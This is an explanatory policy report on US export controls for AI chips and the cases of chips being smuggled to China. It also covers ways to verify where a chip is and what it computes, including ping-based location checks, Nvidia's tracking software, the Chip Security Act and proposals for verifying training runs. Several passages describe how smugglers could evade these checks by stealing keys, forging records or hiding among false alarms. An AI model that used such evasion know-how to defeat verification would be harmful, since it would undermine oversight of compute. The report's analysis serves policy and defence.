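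At $500,000 for eight chips, $510 million buys about 8,000 chips, all in roughly three weeks. The low end of Grunewald and Fist's estimate is 10,000 chips for all of 2024. The allegation concerns a different year and may fail in court, but if it is true, the low end looks implausible for 2025.

The men allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of replica servers to show auditors. According to the indictment, they used a hair dryer to loosen the labels and serial-number stickers on real machines.

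The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia hardware and that American officials were investigating whether some of it had gone to China. Nvidia said at the time that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no sign of diversion. No charge or public finding has established what happened. Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Much of the industry considered such rentals legal until the November rule, so Megaspeed could have served Chinese customers on a large scale without smuggling any chips.

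The suspicions became a political crisis in the fall of 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November amid scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and that the board reinstated him 11 days later. The Chinese government called related espionage allegations unfounded. On December 1, Huang testified under oath behind closed doors. The Business Times reports that, according to a congressman who was present, Huang accepted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

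In another case, a data center used by China Telecom contained Nvidia B300s, which are too advanced for sale to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

### Who enforces the rules

BIS has fewer than 600 employees to handle all dual-use exports, including chips. Congress gave it about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million, and reserved at least $10 million for enforcing the limits on who may use advanced chips and how. In 2025, BIS had about a dozen export control officers abroad, only one of whom covered Southeast Asia.

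In fiscal year 2023, BIS completed about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide, across all types of products. The IAEA carries out about twice as many field verifications a year. It works at known sites and can return to the same building until the figures make sense, whereas a BIS officer may visit a company only once. The November rule will add license applications, customer records and monthly reports to BIS's workload.

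BIS can impose large fines on companies that American law can reach. In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending $126 million of equipment to China without licenses. The fine was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods. But the shipments took place in 2021 and 2022, so the equipment could have been in use for more than three years before BIS imposed the penalty.

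Even the maximum fine may not deter a middleman. Suppose he earns half the value of a shipment by smuggling it and would pay a fine of twice its value if caught. Leaving aside prison, he profits on average if his chance of being caught is below 25 percent. The fine deters a shell company even less if it has no assets to pay with.

### Are Chinese developers short of compute?

Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its report on a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's knowledge to training it with less computing power than leading American companies use. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power and left little for research.

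These people might have reasons to exaggerate, since a good model looks more impressive if it was built on a tight budget, and complaints can help win government support. Prices are harder to fake, and the Financial Times found that buyers in China were paying roughly 50 percent more than Americans for servers with controlled chips. They would hardly pay that much more if they had enough good chips.

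Chinese factories have not made up for the chips that export controls block. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the total computing power of Huawei's output was about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2 percent by 2027, because Nvidia was improving its chips faster. Restrictions on chipmaking machines probably explain much of this shortfall, as do the controls BIS imposed in December 2024 on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need.

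Critics reply that the controls are speeding up the Chinese industry they are supposed to hold back. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made in China, a more advanced process than the controls were meant to allow. Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected market in which to grow and improve. Money that would have gone to Nvidia now pays for Chinese engineers and software. Developers who rewrite their programs for Huawei's chips may not return to Nvidia.

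The argument is right that the controls contribute, but they are only part of the cause. China had spent heavily on chip self-sufficiency for years before 2022, and in 2025 its own regulators discouraged companies from buying the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed. Beijing can create a protected market for Huawei without American controls. Selling China more American chips would ease the shortage immediately, but the effect on Huawei's progress would be slower and less certain.

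A shortage of chips also hasn't kept Chinese companies from building strong models. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests about four months after a preview of o1 came out. Developers can save computing power with better methods, and they can study the outputs of American models. But a country with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. Denial seems to have limited the amount of AI China can develop and use more than the quality of its best models. That limit matters if the United States fears an economy or an army that needs millions of AI agents, and much less if it fears a single dangerous model.

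Rhodium Group's *All In*, written after the October 2023 rules, described the policy as a bet that American technology would advance faster than China could replace it and that allies would eventually go along with the controls. The first prediction has held up better than the second so far, which is why Congress is considering the MATCH Act.

### What CoCom achieved

The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc was a similar bet that lasted more than 40 years. The United States and its allies began coordinating it through CoCom in 1950. Members agreed on lists of goods to withhold, and each could veto another's request for an exception. CoCom had no treaty or inspectors, and governments enforced its decisions through their own laws.

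CoCom probably helped keep the Soviet Union behind in computing. Around 1970, Soviet planners chose to copy IBM's System/360 computers instead of developing their own designs, and they never caught up. But Soviet industry was also bad at turning research into reliable products, so it is hard to say how much of the delay CoCom caused. China's electronics industry is far more capable than the Soviet Union's was.

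The allies often disagreed. In the early 1950s they restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union because the United States insisted. Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 because it wanted the trade, and others followed. American officials could object, but they couldn't make the embargo work without the other suppliers.

In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno draw lessons from this history for today's controls on China. Washington had to settle disputes among its own agencies, persuade companies to give up sales, and keep allies in agreement, at a time when the Soviet Union traded little with the West. They argue that each task is harder now because China is a major customer and supplier for the allies whose help Washington needs, and because private companies that depend on global sales lead the development of the technology.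 They think controls are more likely to work if they cover a short list of goods that allies also consider dangerous.

AI chips meet part of that standard. The list is short, and a few companies in friendly countries control most of the supply. But some allies disagree with the United States about which Chinese uses are dangerous, and the H200 decision made it harder for Washington to argue that allies should give up their own sales.

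In CoCom's most famous failure, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The sales took place between 1982 and 1984, and the export papers described simpler machines that were legal to sell. Western governments learned of the deal only after an employee of a Japanese trading company that had helped arrange it reported it to CoCom at the end of 1985. By then the machines had been in a Leningrad shipyard for more than a year.

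## How can one verify where a chip is and who holds it?

To find Toshiba's milling machines, Western governments needed someone who knew about the deal to come forward. Data centers normally connect their AI chips to a network, so a verifier could check the chips from a distance by sending each one a message and timing the reply.

### How a reply limits distance

Researchers call this method delay-based, or ping-based, location verification. It adds a clock to the attestation that many AI chips can already perform:

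1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends a new random number to the machine that houses the chip and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number, and the machine returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the timer, checks the signature and converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The chip can't sign the number before it arrives, so the reply can't return sooner than a signal could travel both ways. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond, which gives:

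maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. The chip is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and signing takes time. If signing took 5 of the 10 milliseconds, the true limit would be 500 km. The verifier can subtract the signing time only if it is sure that nobody can make the chip sign faster.

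Radio and laser links can carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would assume that a chip whose reply completes a round trip in 10 milliseconds could be up to 1,500 km away. If the landmark is in Singapore, that still rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. Ruling out China is harder from Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the border, because the reply would have to arrive within about one millisecond. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks near places with a high risk of diversion.

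Satellite positioning is more precise, but its signals are weak indoors and a nearby transmitter can imitate them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, concludes that the delay-based method is harder to fake and precise enough for export controls.

The method is also cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware, a chip's built-in software, would cost under $1 million, and running the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. About 25 servers with eight B200s each would cost $12.5 million on the Chinese black market. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100.

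### What silence means

A fast, valid reply shows that whatever holds the key was near the landmark at that moment. A slow reply is weak evidence, since network congestion could cause it. A chip that is switched off or still in a warehouse can't reply.

Smugglers often move chips before anyone installs them, so no ping would record the journey. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald explains that a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China. American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments, but only where they already suspected diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

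A chip's failure to reply is more informative if a rule requires every exported chip to reply by a deadline and regularly after that. Suppose 10,000 chips in Malaysia have been replying. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, about 45 of the Malaysian chips would fail in a year. Hardware failures could therefore explain why 40 chips stopped replying, but not 2,000. A smuggler who diverted only a few chips at a time could pass them off as broken unless inspectors asked to see the dead chips.

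### How a smuggler could fake a location

Supporters and researchers disagree about how easily a smuggler could manipulate the delay. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that added delay only enlarges the area where the chip might be, which would look suspicious. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could also shorten the delay with private fiber lines. Whether that would fool the verifier depends on how it calculates distance. No signal travels faster than light, so a maximum distance based on the speed of light holds even for a private line. But ordinary internet traffic takes detours, and a verifier that estimates distance from typical delays could mistake a distant chip on a fast private line for a nearby one on an ordinary connection.

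Stolen keys are a more serious threat. Someone who extracted a chip's private key could install it in a cheap computer in Malaysia, which would then send fast, correctly signed replies in place of a chip running in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that adversaries with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key, and smugglers have that access. They propose instead identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but the tests were too small to show whether it could tell millions of chips apart. A smuggler who took over a landmark server could also falsify the timings without touching a chip.

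### Inspections, cameras and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald rate eight methods for checking where a chip is and who has it, including the delay-based method. They call a method "novel" if nobody yet uses it for export controls but it could work with existing technology or rules.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
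| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Inspection by fixed video cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location verification | Novel | High | Not invasive |
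| Enhanced customer checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of customer checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |

An auditor can pick chips at random and trace their paperwork from the manufacturer to the data center, comparing the license with invoices, carriers' tracking data and warehouse receipts. A smuggler can forge any of these records. The paperwork is also hard to trace past the few large distributors, because they sell through many small resellers around the world.

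With the Super Micro replicas in mind, Avellar and Grunewald advise on-site inspectors to verify the credentials of the people escorting them, test whether the machines work and look for tampered stickers. Inspectors also need to know which chips should be there, and BIS often can't tell them. Its license and export records show how many chips a company has received over time, which may differ from how many a site holds now. Its ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs.

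Auditors can inspect a site by video instead of travelling to it. In a walkthrough, an employee carries a camera wherever the auditor directs, opens racks on request and holds up a code that the auditor has just supplied. These unpredictable requests make it harder to substitute an AI-generated video. Fixed cameras can monitor the site continuously. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using cameras with a cryptographic certificate in their hardware and placing each in view of another, so that the second camera would record tampering with the first.

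A random return request brings the chip to the inspector. BIS would choose a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a place such as an American embassy or consulate, where staff would check it and send it back. If 2,000 of 10,000 chips were missing, ten requests would have an 89 percent chance of including at least one missing chip, according to the sampling formula that nuclear inspectors use. If only 100 were missing, BIS would need 228 requests for a 90 percent chance.

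The "high" rating seems generous for countries near China. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a well-organized smuggler might fetch a chip and mail it from Malaysia before the deadline. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established carrier such as DHL, which makes this harder, but the carrier's records would show only where it collected the chip and not where the chip was the day before.

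### Finding out who the customer is

Confirming that a chip is in the right building doesn't establish who owns it. Exporters already ask for documents, mostly to confirm that customers are not fronts for restricted buyers. Under enhanced checks, exporters would use specialized software to search corporate filings for hidden owners and links to blacklisted companies. They would also look for orders that don't fit the buyer's stated needs, or equipment that wouldn't suit the site.

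These checks work best before a sale. They can't detect a later change in the buyer's ownership, so Avellar and Grunewald do not recommend them for continuous monitoring. An exporter also has a reason to be lax, because it wants the sale. Independent auditors could check whether exporters had done the checks properly, but the United States has no system for accrediting such auditors.

### Which methods are worth the money?

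In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen comparing physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation met all four criteria, and that the others all fell short on security. CSET is therefore more skeptical of mailing in chips than Avellar and Grunewald are.

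The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each of the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This result held across the values they varied, but it depends on assumptions that all the scenarios share. If smugglers learned to extract keys cheaply, pings could miss many diverted chips no matter how much was spent on them. CSET recommends combining pings with a small number of physical inspections, which Feldgoise says would be especially useful for following up on suspicious cases.

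Feldgoise expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks nobody can know how much of it they would deter. Even a modest effect could be worthwhile. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory. The House version had sponsors from both parties, including Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a later version as an addition to the defense act on June 28, 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips sent abroad. Commerce could choose from:

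- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements by an American company, its subsidiary or another entity Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for
- pings through a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware
- other methods that show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips to a country of concern

The bill's "attestations" are statements by companies and don't involve a key inside a chip. An American company that makes one must certify that it has continuous control over how the chips are operated, repaired and disposed of. By themselves, such statements are weak verification because they rest on the company's word. But an American cloud company has far more to lose from lying than a shell company in Malaysia, and the bill lets Commerce set different requirements for different companies and regions.

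Commerce's final rule "may include" a duty to report to BIS whenever the chosen method still fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Commerce could also keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply that information.

Within 210 days, Commerce would have to give Congress a plan, including any recommendations for relaxing export limits on chips with such mechanisms. This resembles the nuclear suppliers' bargain, but the bill wouldn't guarantee any buyer easier access.

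The bill says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, which would disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which would stop it from working outside an approved area. It also doesn't direct Commerce to require location features that need physical changes to chips. This is weaker than a ban because it leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact. The bill's requirements don't apply to chips in the United States. Commerce could also waive them if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips.

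### How the bill changed

The August 2025 draft, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), required every covered chip, before export, to have a mechanism that "permits location verification". The June 2026 version instead requires a mechanism that can show whether a chip has been diverted, so a company can comply without the chip itself reporting anything.

The earlier approach required companies to notify the government if they obtained credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The 2026 version lets Commerce decide whether to require reporting, but the duty would be broader. A company would have to report a chip that had stopped communicating, even without evidence that anyone had moved it.

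Commerce also gained more discretion between March and June. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's March text required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The June version requires verification only as far as it agrees with Commerce's recommendations, so an unenthusiastic administration could recommend very little.

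Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the March text calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which could give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive. The June text has the same wording. The bill would let Commerce order surprise visits but wouldn't require them. Rehman also thinks the one-year deadline is too long.

The final text had not been released in early December, but Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* that the chip bills changed little, so this bill probably still gives companies an alternative to pings. If it becomes law this month, Commerce's final rule could come as late as December 2027.

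### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia already has software that can show which country a chip is in, the company confirmed to Reuters. Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service to help data centers monitor temperatures, power use and faults.

The service, now called Fleet Intelligence, uses a small program that customers install on their servers. As Nvidia explained in May 2026, the program collects measurements of a chip's configuration, which the chip signs. An Nvidia server then compares them with the expected values and reports whether the chip passed. These checks can run daily and work on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system also uses communication delays to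 assess whether chips are in authorized places.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. One server company with a base in Malaysia told Martin that it would gladly promise to install the software if this helped its customers get approval for chips.

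This could become a condition of supply without a new law, but it has gaps. The number of chips the software covers is less than a quarter of the estimated number smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. For now, Nvidia both profits from the sale and runs the check, although it says the results will help with BIS inspections. A government-run landmark network would give officials evidence that did not depend on Nvidia's word.

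### Is tracking feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) adds that, according to Foster, they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not comment.

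Foster's account is secondhand, but Nvidia's own product supports it, because the company could hardly require customers to use location software a few weeks later if the basic technique didn't work. The industry's better argument is that nobody has publicly shown that pings work across millions of chips when some owners are trying to defeat them.

In May 2025, *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Tech Policy Press) doubted that real-time tracking was feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers in complicated facilities involving many parties. Nvidia's rollout has weakened that objection, at least for customers willing to cooperate.

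### Back doors and spying

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged back-door risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. A back door is a hidden way to bypass a system's security. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025), Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and argued that such features would give hackers a way in.

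Supporters of the bill answer that a location check is neither. The landmark needs only a signature and the reply time, and it gains no control over the chip. The Heritage Foundation notes that the check can confirm a location without sending any other data. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, adds that data centers already record each chip's power use and temperature, which could reveal when a company trains a model. It also rejects comparisons with the Clipper chip, a 1990s American proposal for encryption hardware that the government could have accessed.

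The supporters are mostly right that pings, as designed, do not create a back door. But a ping does add software that must respond to outside messages, and any flaw in that software could help an attacker. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) criticizes the bill for creating this attack surface. Foreign buyers also have to trust that an American company's firmware does only what the company claims. Nvidia publishes the code of the program that runs on customers' servers, which helps, but a buyer would also need to check the firmware inside the chip.

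The supporters' answer on privacy is less convincing. The CAIS Action Fund says location data stays with companies unless they have credible evidence of a problem. But the June 2026 text would allow Commerce to keep its own record of every covered chip and its user. That record would help investigators, but a spy who obtained it would learn where much of the world's AI computing power is. The group's example of confirming that a chip is within 50 miles is also optimistic, because the signed reply would have to return within 0.8 milliseconds.

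Some buyers will also worry about stricter laws later. The current bill would let officials locate diverted chips but not switch them off. According to Infobae, Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require a license to operate advanced chips, with each chip verifying its license before it connects. If a government could refuse to renew that license, it would have something close to a kill switch.

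Even a perfect location check would not show who controls a chip or what it is used for, which matters most to some critics. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which might run ordinary cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The chip's replies to a landmark would look the same in both cases.

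## How can one verify what a chip was used for?

An inspector standing beside the chip in that Singapore server couldn't tell what it was running either. Permitted and forbidden training runs need the same hardware and may differ only in their code and data (Shavit, 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*).

The owner of a chip knows what it ran but has good reasons not to show anyone. A model's weights and training data are trade secrets, and customers' requests are private. A rival government that obtained the weights could copy the model. The verifier therefore needs evidence about a computation without seeing most of it. The prover, the party that must show it is following the rules, needs to know that nothing beyond that evidence will leak.

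### Hashes and commitments

Most proposals for solving this problem rely on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called its hash. The widely used SHA-256 turns "hello" into a 64-digit base-16 number beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Anyone who has the file can compute its hash quickly. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash, or to recover a long, unpredictable file from its hash.

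A developer can use a hash to commit to a list of its training data. Suppose it hashes the list in March and gives the verifier only the hash. In September it shows the list to an inspector, who computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, the developer has not changed the list since March. The list could still have been false from the start, so the verifier also needs a way to compare it with what the chips did.

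### Shavit's scheme

Shavit's proposal connects a developer's records to its chips in four steps:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, a chip's firmware briefly pauses it, copies the part of the model's weights in its memory, and records a hash of the copy.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, consisting of the data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights saved along the way. It gives the verifier hashes of the transcript.
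3. The verifier picks chips at random, checks them for tampering and reads the hashes they recorded.
4. For each recorded hash, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The verifier reruns a few short stretches of the training and checks that each ends close to the next saved copy.

The firmware chooses random moments because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in innocent weights just beforehand. The verifier accepts a close match in step 4 because tiny differences in how chips round numbers make two runs diverge. The reruns take place on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the verifier learns whether the transcript passed but does not see the data.

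A verifier may need to inspect only a small sample of a company's chips. Suppose a rule limits training runs to 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company with 100,000 H100s uses twice that to train one model. Only weights recorded in the second half of the run are evidence of a violation, because the company could have stopped at the limit. To finish that half in 30 days, the company needs about 3,900 chips running at full speed. About 95 percent of them will record at least one hash of the weights in that time, so roughly 3.7 percent of the company's chips will hold evidence. Checking 62 random chips that month gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that does, according to Shavit's formula, which resembles the one nuclear inspectors use for cans of plutonium.

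Smaller runs are much harder to catch. If the limit were 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, the verifier would have to check about 2,000 of the company's chips each month. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA employed in 2021, could watch for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP across 10 million chips worldwide. The estimate assumes the verifier knows who owns every chip, which requires the checks on location and ownership described earlier.

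A cheating developer could also submit a false transcript, for instance by claiming that the recorded weights were the random numbers with which every training run begins. The verifier can prevent this by requiring developers to generate their starting weights with a public formula. Developers could also commit to their data and settings before training, when they cannot yet know which weights a chip will record. Committing in advance doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces much of its own data during training.

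Shavit left the general problem unsolved. He adapted an earlier method for proving who trained a model, and other researchers had already found ways to defeat that earlier method. Fakes are harder to detect here because the cheater knows the true training transcript and may be willing to use more computing power on a convincing fake than on the original run. Shavit suggested that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. He also knew of no straightforward way to tell AI training from climate modeling and other scientific work, so some chips would need exemptions and a verifier could vouch only for the rest.

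### Six layers of verification

Governments could rely on more than one method. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. The table shows what each would contribute and how ready they judged it to be.

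| Layer | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which code and data produced a model or an answer | Some versions are common but probably breakable; strong ones may require new chips |
| Network taps | Whether data moving between chips fits the declared work | Some could be added to existing chips; the best need redesigned network hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done | Could be added to existing chips; methods of analysis are incomplete |
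| Whistleblower programs | Violations that employees know about and report | Could start with little preparation; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in what employees say about their work | Could start with little preparation; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Violations that spying can uncover, even without the prover's cooperation | Already in use; hard for other countries to check |

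The sensors work somewhat like a nuclear material balance. Suppose a data center's operator declares work that should keep its chips 60 percent busy, but the power meters show them running near their limit. Either the declared work was very inefficient or the chips also did something else. To check whether the declared work was real, the verifier would also rerun parts of it, as Shavit proposed.

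The three layers that rely on people are the simplest, and they can reveal undeclared data centers. Large AI projects involve many potential informants. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. But a government could give secret work to a small, closely watched team, and as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will know enough to report anything. Baker and colleagues expected that cheaters could get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress.

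### Why put the checks outside the chip?

Security features inside a chip are best placed to detect what it computes. But the prover keeps the chip in its own building and can attack it in private for as long as it likes. Shavit notes that hardware security experts generally expect someone with unlimited physical access to be able to defeat a chip's attestation.

According to Baker and colleagues, individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken security features made by leading companies. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting data in use and establishing that a processor can be trusted. A state would have far more money and time than most of these researchers. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, but not flaws in the circuits themselves, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would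 cost $120 billion.

Two rival governments also have to worry about who made the chip. Washington would be unlikely to accept a Chinese-made chip's signed statement that China was keeping the rules, and Beijing already suspects that American chips contain back doors. Inspecting the hardware may not reveal tampering. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which was nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two nuclear powers could both trust for inspecting warheads. According to Cankaya, they have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

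A monitor outside the chip avoids part of this problem. Each side can build its own from simple parts, without slowing the AI chips or waiting for a new generation of them. Cankaya thinks governments and companies would probably accept such equipment if it cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitored, and ideally less than 1 percent.

Outside monitors also provide less information. Baker and colleagues think these monitors suit agreements that can tolerate some undeclared computing, because estimating a chip's work from its traffic or power use is imprecise. Precise results might require a device for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

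### One request through a low-trust design

Cankaya's draft describes a system in which neither government has to trust the other's processors. Suppose a customer asks an AI model to summarize a contract.

1. The request enters the data center through a cable fitted with a network tap, a device that copies passing traffic. The tap receives the request mixed with everything else on the cable.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups and sends out only the hashes. A glass splitter divides the light signal so that the owner and the verifier receive identical copies. The owner computes the same hashes from its own records to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
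3. The owner keeps the traffic itself, along with a list of which hashes cover which requests.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, including one that covers the contract summary.
5. The owner feeds the matching data into a sealed facility inside its own data center. The facility contains at least three separate computer systems: one the owner trusts, one the verifier trusts and one a third party trusts. Each checks that the data matches the hash.
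6. Each system reruns the request on the declared model and compares the result with the recorded answer. It also checks whether the rules allow that model and that use.
7. The systems compare their conclusions. If they agree, the facility releases an answer in a format that both sides approved in advance. If nothing is wrong, this can be as little as a list of the hashes checked.

The verifier learns that a sampled request was legitimate but doesn't learn that it concerned a contract. An owner who can't produce matching data fails the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, either the owner made a false declaration or something malfunctioned, and the two sides have to investigate. If the three systems disagree, nothing leaves the facility.

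Rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, and those chips may not be trustworthy either. Cankaya proposes sending the request to a fast, untrusted chip and having a small trusted computer compare the chip's output with the recorded answer. The chip never receives the recorded answer, so it can't fake a match even if it has been sabotaged.

The number of random checks needed to detect a given rate of violations does not grow with the size of the data center. If 0.1 percent of requests broke the rules, 3,000 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. In Cankaya's example, a data center with 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day, so a rate of 0.1 percent would mean 17 million forbidden requests a day. Random checks can catch a company that misuses its chips on a large scale, but they would probably miss someone who needs only a few hundred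 answers about building a weapon.

The calculation also assumes that the facility recognizes every violation it examines. Checking whether the owner ran an approved model is fairly easy. But to decide whether a customer was planning a cyberattack, the facility might use another AI model as an inspector, which would sometimes raise false alarms. One reader of the draft objected that a cheater could hide among the false alarms, because a verifier who sees many of them will learn to ignore them. Cankaya acknowledges that telling cheating from error is an unsolved problem, and the draft leaves the investigation procedure to future work.

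Another objection was that exact reruns would force a company to freeze its software, since small changes can alter the result. Cankaya replied that common programs for running finished models already give identical results under fixed conditions. Cankaya has also reproduced the calculations of a 4-billion-parameter model exactly in software. The reader accepted this for finished models but not for training, which Cankaya also considers harder. In training, thousands of chips may exchange data constantly, so the verifier would have to tap much faster internal cables or treat the whole cluster as one unit.

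Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed facility. Such a proof shows mathematically that a computation gave a certain result, and anyone can check it without seeing the private data. One existing system takes about 13 minutes on an Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over a text of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). That is slow, but the verifier samples only a few thousand requests, and 100 such chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day.

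### A design for the tap

In June 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues described the tap in much more detail in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They simulated it in Python but did not build it. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built hashing and traffic-cleaning devices that run at about the required speed, so the gap may be closable, but nobody had tested the complete design.

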